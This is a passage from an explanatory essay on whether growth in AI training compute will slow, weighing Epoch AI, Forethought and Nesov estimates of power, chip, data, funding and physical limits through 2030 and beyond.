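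Dettmers has a stronger case on number formats. Nvidia's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference* reports that switching to 4-bit numbers helped its chips train a large model 1.9 times as fast as in Nvidia's previous entry in the same benchmark, which used 8 bits. Shorter formats give a one-off gain, as he argued. But Nvidia also says its Rubin chips have 3.5 times the peak speed of Blackwell in 4-bit training, and since both use the same format, this gain comes from the chips. Peak speeds overstate the gains from new hardware, and Rubin's measured gain in MLPerf training was at most twofold per GPU. Even so, a twofold gain is the kind of meaningful improvement that Dettmers thought was over.

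He predicted a wall within one or two years, and the first year has ended without one. New computing capacity kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the record for the largest data centre rose by more than half between December 2025 and May 2026. He also warned that expensive AI hardware could lose its value quickly, but the hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. The second year runs to December 2027.

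His point about cost holds up better, because spending does explain most of the growth in compute. But this was already true before GPUs supposedly stopped improving. Epoch AI found that the cost of training frontier models had been rising about 2.5-fold a year. A trend like that has to end for financial reasons, whether or not chips have reached a physical limit.

Fu was right that the models of late 2025 did not mark a plateau. METR's time horizons have kept lengthening rapidly, although better methods contributed to that as well as bigger clusters. He is also right that much computing capacity goes unused, but using more of it would help only to a limited extent. Going from 20% of peak speed to 100% would make training five times faster, which equals one year's growth in frontier training compute. A more realistic target is about 40%, which Llama 3's training reached, and that doubling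 would equal about five months' growth. The potential gain is larger for models that answer users, but much of the lost time there is spent waiting for memory, which better software can only partly fix.

The two essays also use different standards for AGI. Dettmers requires AGI to do physical work economically, and he expects robots to have a limited effect because data about the physical world is expensive to collect. AI could therefore keep improving at research, programming and office work for years without contradicting his title.

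### Limits on growth until 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, when it would reach about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times what was used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four possible bottlenecks would allow.

| Bottleneck | Likely supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
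|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays between chips | (depends on the network) | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The delays matter because the network trains in steps, processing a batch of text and adjusting its weights before it starts the next batch. In each step, signals have to pass through every layer and back again. Larger batches spread this delay over more text, but beyond a certain size, adding more text improves the network very little. Delay is the most distant limit. Power is likely to limit growth first, followed by the supply of chips, specifically of stacked memory and the packaging that joins it to the processor.

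The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1, a model that Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s:

1. Each H100 needs about 1,700 watts once cooling, networking and other equipment are included, so the whole run needed about 27 megawatts.
2. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger.
3. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to save another factor of two, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24.
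4. The run would therefore need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1's, or nearly 6 gigawatts.

*AI in 2030* estimates that a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. A shorter run would need more power. If runs stay near the 72 days that Llama 3.1 took, the requirement rises to about 17 gigawatts, more than Epoch AI thought a single site could obtain.

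The supply of power has grown faster than the 2024 analysis assumed. That analysis expected all the AI data centres in the United States to have about 30 gigawatts by 2030, and the company with the most power to be able to use about 8 of them for one training run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI alone went from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and forecasts more than ten in 2027. Outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. Some of this capacity may be outside the United States, and most of it serves users or runs experiments, but 8 gigawatts for one training run by 2030 now looks like a low estimate.

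Electricity is more a source of delay than an absolute limit, because companies can build their own supply. The 2024 analysis estimated that power plants and related equipment would cost about 40% as much as the GPUs they would serve, and that gas or solar plants would take three to five years to arrange. A company that decides in 2026 could have the power by 2030, but one that waits until 2028 might not.

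Such delays get longer as projects grow. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long each scale of investment takes to turn into working compute.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
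| Re-equip a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year of delay. Investors could pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, but the returns are so uncertain that they are more likely to expand in stages, checking after each one whether the new models earn enough to justify the next. Each stage then has to wait for the one before, and the waits get longer. If OpenAI's stock of compute kept growing at the 2.2-fold a year that Epoch AI measured, it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. With the growing delays, it would get there around 2035.

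Lead times can be shorter than this. xAI finished the first stage of Colossus in 122 days, although a site of that size normally takes one to two years. Spending has not slowed so far. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year. These companies can expand faster than the lead times suggest because they mostly rent data centres that cloud companies build and that other customers could otherwise use.

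### How much room the leading developers have left

AI companies can gain computing power by renting a growing share of the world's chips, but only until that share is large. Epoch AI estimated that companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were in operation. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Anthropic probably more than a million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. These three companies used 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute. The total was probably still less than half when the AI laboratories of Google and Meta, which use only part of their parent companies' chips, were included. The estimates are tentative, especially for Google and Meta.

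So the leading developers can still grow faster than the supply of chips. If OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled theirs each year while the total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach 80% within five. If the other large laboratories grew as fast, growth in the chip supply would limit them all sooner.

Individual training runs have more room to grow than the companies do. *AI in 2030* estimates that a frontier run in 2025 used about 2.5% of the world's AI chips while it lasted. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the chip supply 2.5-fold, this share doubles every year, reaching 20% in 2028 and passing 100% in 2031. A single run is unlikely to get far beyond 20%, because companies also need chips to serve users and run experiments, and several companies compete for the supply. Fivefold growth is therefore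 likely to end in the last years of the decade, even if nothing disrupts the supply of money or chips.

After that, developers could keep up the pace only if the whole industry expanded faster. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth would require companies to more than double their total spending on AI data centres and chips every year. That spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Doubling it every year would take it to about 16% of output after four years, which is possible only if AI itself makes the economy grow much faster.

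Funding for AI computing is already getting tighter. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to fund further increases by borrowing, selling shares or growing revenue faster. Some developers' revenue has grown very quickly, with Anthropic's annualised figure rising from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but no company can sustain that rate for long. Investors became warier in the autumn, and the PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Developers can also choose to slow down. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks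 to improve security and alignment.

Computing power would keep growing for years even if spending stayed flat. Suppose the capacity added each year has been growing 2.5-fold annually when spending stops rising, and each dollar continues to buy 1.49 times as much computing power as the year before. If no chips wore out, the world's total computing power would grow about 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, and then growth would gradually slow towards 1.49-fold a year. The slowdown would take several years because companies would still be adding chips at the highest rate ever.

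### After spending stops rising

In May 2025 Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, made the most detailed forecast of the slower period, based on the growth of the largest training systems. Developers trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which together performed 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. By 2024 the largest systems had about 100,000 H100s and reached 10²⁰. For 2026, Nesov expected 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips at a site in Abilene, Texas, with a speed of 1.1 × 10²¹. That is about 3.55-fold growth a year, very close to the fivefold trend without the part that came from longer training runs.

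Most of this growth comes from rising spending. The 2024 system cost $4–5 billion and Abilene would cost $22–28 billion, an increase of 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, a system in 2028 would cost about $140 billion, which Nesov considered barely plausible, and one in 2030 about $770 billion, which he did not expect anyone to build unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. If budgets stopped rising, compute would grow only as fast as chips improve for the same price, about 1.4-fold a year, and its doubling time would increase from under seven months to about two years.

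Between 2022 and 2028, training systems would have grown about 2,000-fold. At 1.4-fold a year, another 2,000-fold would take 22 years, until about 2050.

Evidence since then supports the first part of the forecast. Epoch AI expected the Abilene site to reach the equivalent of a million H100s in November 2026, or about 10²¹ operations a second, which is nearly what Nesov had predicted. The next step looks harder, because Nesov's system for 2028 would match 15 million H100s, four times the capacity of the largest site that Epoch AI lists for January 2028. A developer would have to link several sites, or growth would start to slow a little earlier than forecast.

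Readers raised several objections to how slow the forecast expected growth to become. One was that Nvidia's profit margins would shrink, which would cut the cost of data centres by 30 to 60%. Nesov replied that even a 60% cut would happen only once, and would save less than three of the 22 years. Another reader estimated that AI used only 5 to 10% of TSMC's most advanced production, so chip output for AI could rise quickly until AI had taken the spare capacity. After that, the reader expected output to grow about 1.3-fold a year and chip performance 1.2-fold, which multiply to 1.56-fold. At that rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years instead of 22.

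Slower growth in compute would take a while to affect AI's abilities. Developers need time to learn how to use a larger system well, and to adapt their research to a fixed supply of chips. One commenter therefore expected that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.

Nesov also expected text to run short at about the same time, because many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which simpler calculations don't account for. In this design, each token passes through only a small part of the network. This saves compute, but the best such model for a given amount of compute needs more text. If 1/32 of the network is active for each token, the model needs about six times as many tokens per active parameter as an ordinary one. On this basis, a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would ideally use 400 trillion tokens, more than Epoch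 AI's central estimate of all usable public text.

Developers can stretch the supply by repeating text. In experiments from 2023, training on the same text up to five times was nearly as good as training on an equal amount of new text, and up to 15 repetitions still helped somewhat. The run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP that Nesov projected for 2028 would need about 1,400 trillion tokens, or 100 trillion repeated 14 times, which is near the top of that range. A commenter doubted that the results apply to today's models, because the experiments used fewer than a trillion tokens and very large collections already repeat the same ideas in different words.

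### The ceiling in the longer run

If spending and energy supply could keep growing, compute would still meet physical ceilings, most of them within a few decades at the present pace. In a research note of March 2025, Forethought estimated how much room was left. It took Epoch AI's figure of a 200-fold improvement, about two orders of magnitude, as the limit for conventional chips. The estimate for any chip that erases bits has three steps:

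1. At the Landauer limit, one joule can erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits.
2. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and puts out one, so it erases at least 8 bits. Intermediate steps raise this to about 10, which allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule.
3. The best chips of 2025 performed about 10¹³ operations per joule on short number formats, so about 6.5 orders of magnitude remain.

The number of chips could also grow. Forethought estimated that AI used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, that this share could rise a hundredfold, and that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as people now use. Together these would allow compute to grow by about five more orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's energy would add another nine. The table shows how long total compute would take to reach each ceiling if it grew fivefold a year.

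| Ceiling | Orders of magnitude above 2025 | Years at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional chips | 2 | 3 |
| Chips at the Landauer limit | 6.5 | 9 |
| The same chips running on Earth's solar power | 11.5 | 16 |
| The same chips using all the Sun's energy | 20.5 | 29 |

Forethought describes the estimates as rough, and some are already out of date. By mid-2026 AI was drawing tens of gigawatts, closer to 1% of the world's electricity, so its share could grow by roughly 10 to 30 times, rather than 100.

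Forethought also estimated that better software could make each operation about 12 orders of magnitude more valuable. It compared a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP with the roughly 10²⁴ FLOP that a human brain performs during a lifetime of learning, a gap of five orders of magnitude. It then added four to ten more because people spend little of their lives in focused study and because evolution is unlikely to have found the best learning method. The 12 orders of magnitude is the least certain of its figures, because a large model learns many things and nobody knows how many of them a person would also have to learn.

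Epoch AI's GATE, an economic model of how AI could automate work, caps the world's computing at 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year. The equivalent of 20 million H100s, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, can do about 6 × 10²⁹ a year, so the cap is about 300 million times higher. Starting from that level, computing that grew 2.5-fold a year would reach the cap in about 21 years. Ho and colleagues estimated that conventional chips working on 4-bit numbers can reach at most 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. At that efficiency, 2 × 10³⁸ operations would need about 4 × 10²² joules, which is around 70 times the energy the world now uses in a year and a little under 1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth in a year.

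GATE's ceiling shows what physics might permit, but the model's forecasts of how quickly people would approach it are much less reliable. The model calculates that investing $25 trillion in AI immediately would be best, a result Epoch AI itself calls dubious. It represents only roughly the years needed to build factories and power plants, and those delays are the main reason to expect a slowdown this decade.

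### Could AI speed up the making of chips?

All the forecasts of a slowdown assume that people continue to design chips and build factories at roughly today's speed. Forethought considers what would happen if AI took over this work. It distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips, or uses robots to build more chips. Each improvement would provide more or better AI to work on the next. The software loop could run fastest because it needs no new factories, and the chip production loop could be slowest.

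The case is strongest for chip design, which provides most of the yearly gain in AI chips' energy efficiency. Design work is mostly thinking and simulation, which AI could do. New designs also don't need a new factory if manufacturers can make them on existing equipment.

Dettmers rejects the argument because he thinks GPUs and the transformer are close to physically optimal, so even a superintelligent AI would have little left to find and could only fill gaps. He also argues that intelligence would not speed up developing, manufacturing and testing memory chips. His claim about GPUs conflicts with their recent gains and with the 70-fold improvement that may remain before conventional chips reach their ceiling. His argument about memory is harder to answer, because memory already limits many AI systems and engineers improve it largely through slow physical experiments.

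Amdahl's law also applies to building chip factories. Epoch AI estimates that getting a new advanced chip factory takes four to five years, including about two and a half to three years of construction. If AI eliminated all the planning, permits and negotiation, the total would fall by only about 40%. Shortening it further would require robots that build faster than people do, or governments willing to spend heavily to speed up every stage. Epoch AI considers both possible but does not expect them to prevent a slowdown.

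Factories that would relieve a shortage in 2029 have to be under construction by about 2026 or 2027, before AI can do much to speed up the work. An AI able to transform chipmaking would probably arrive too late to prevent a slowdown, but it could end one in the 2030s.
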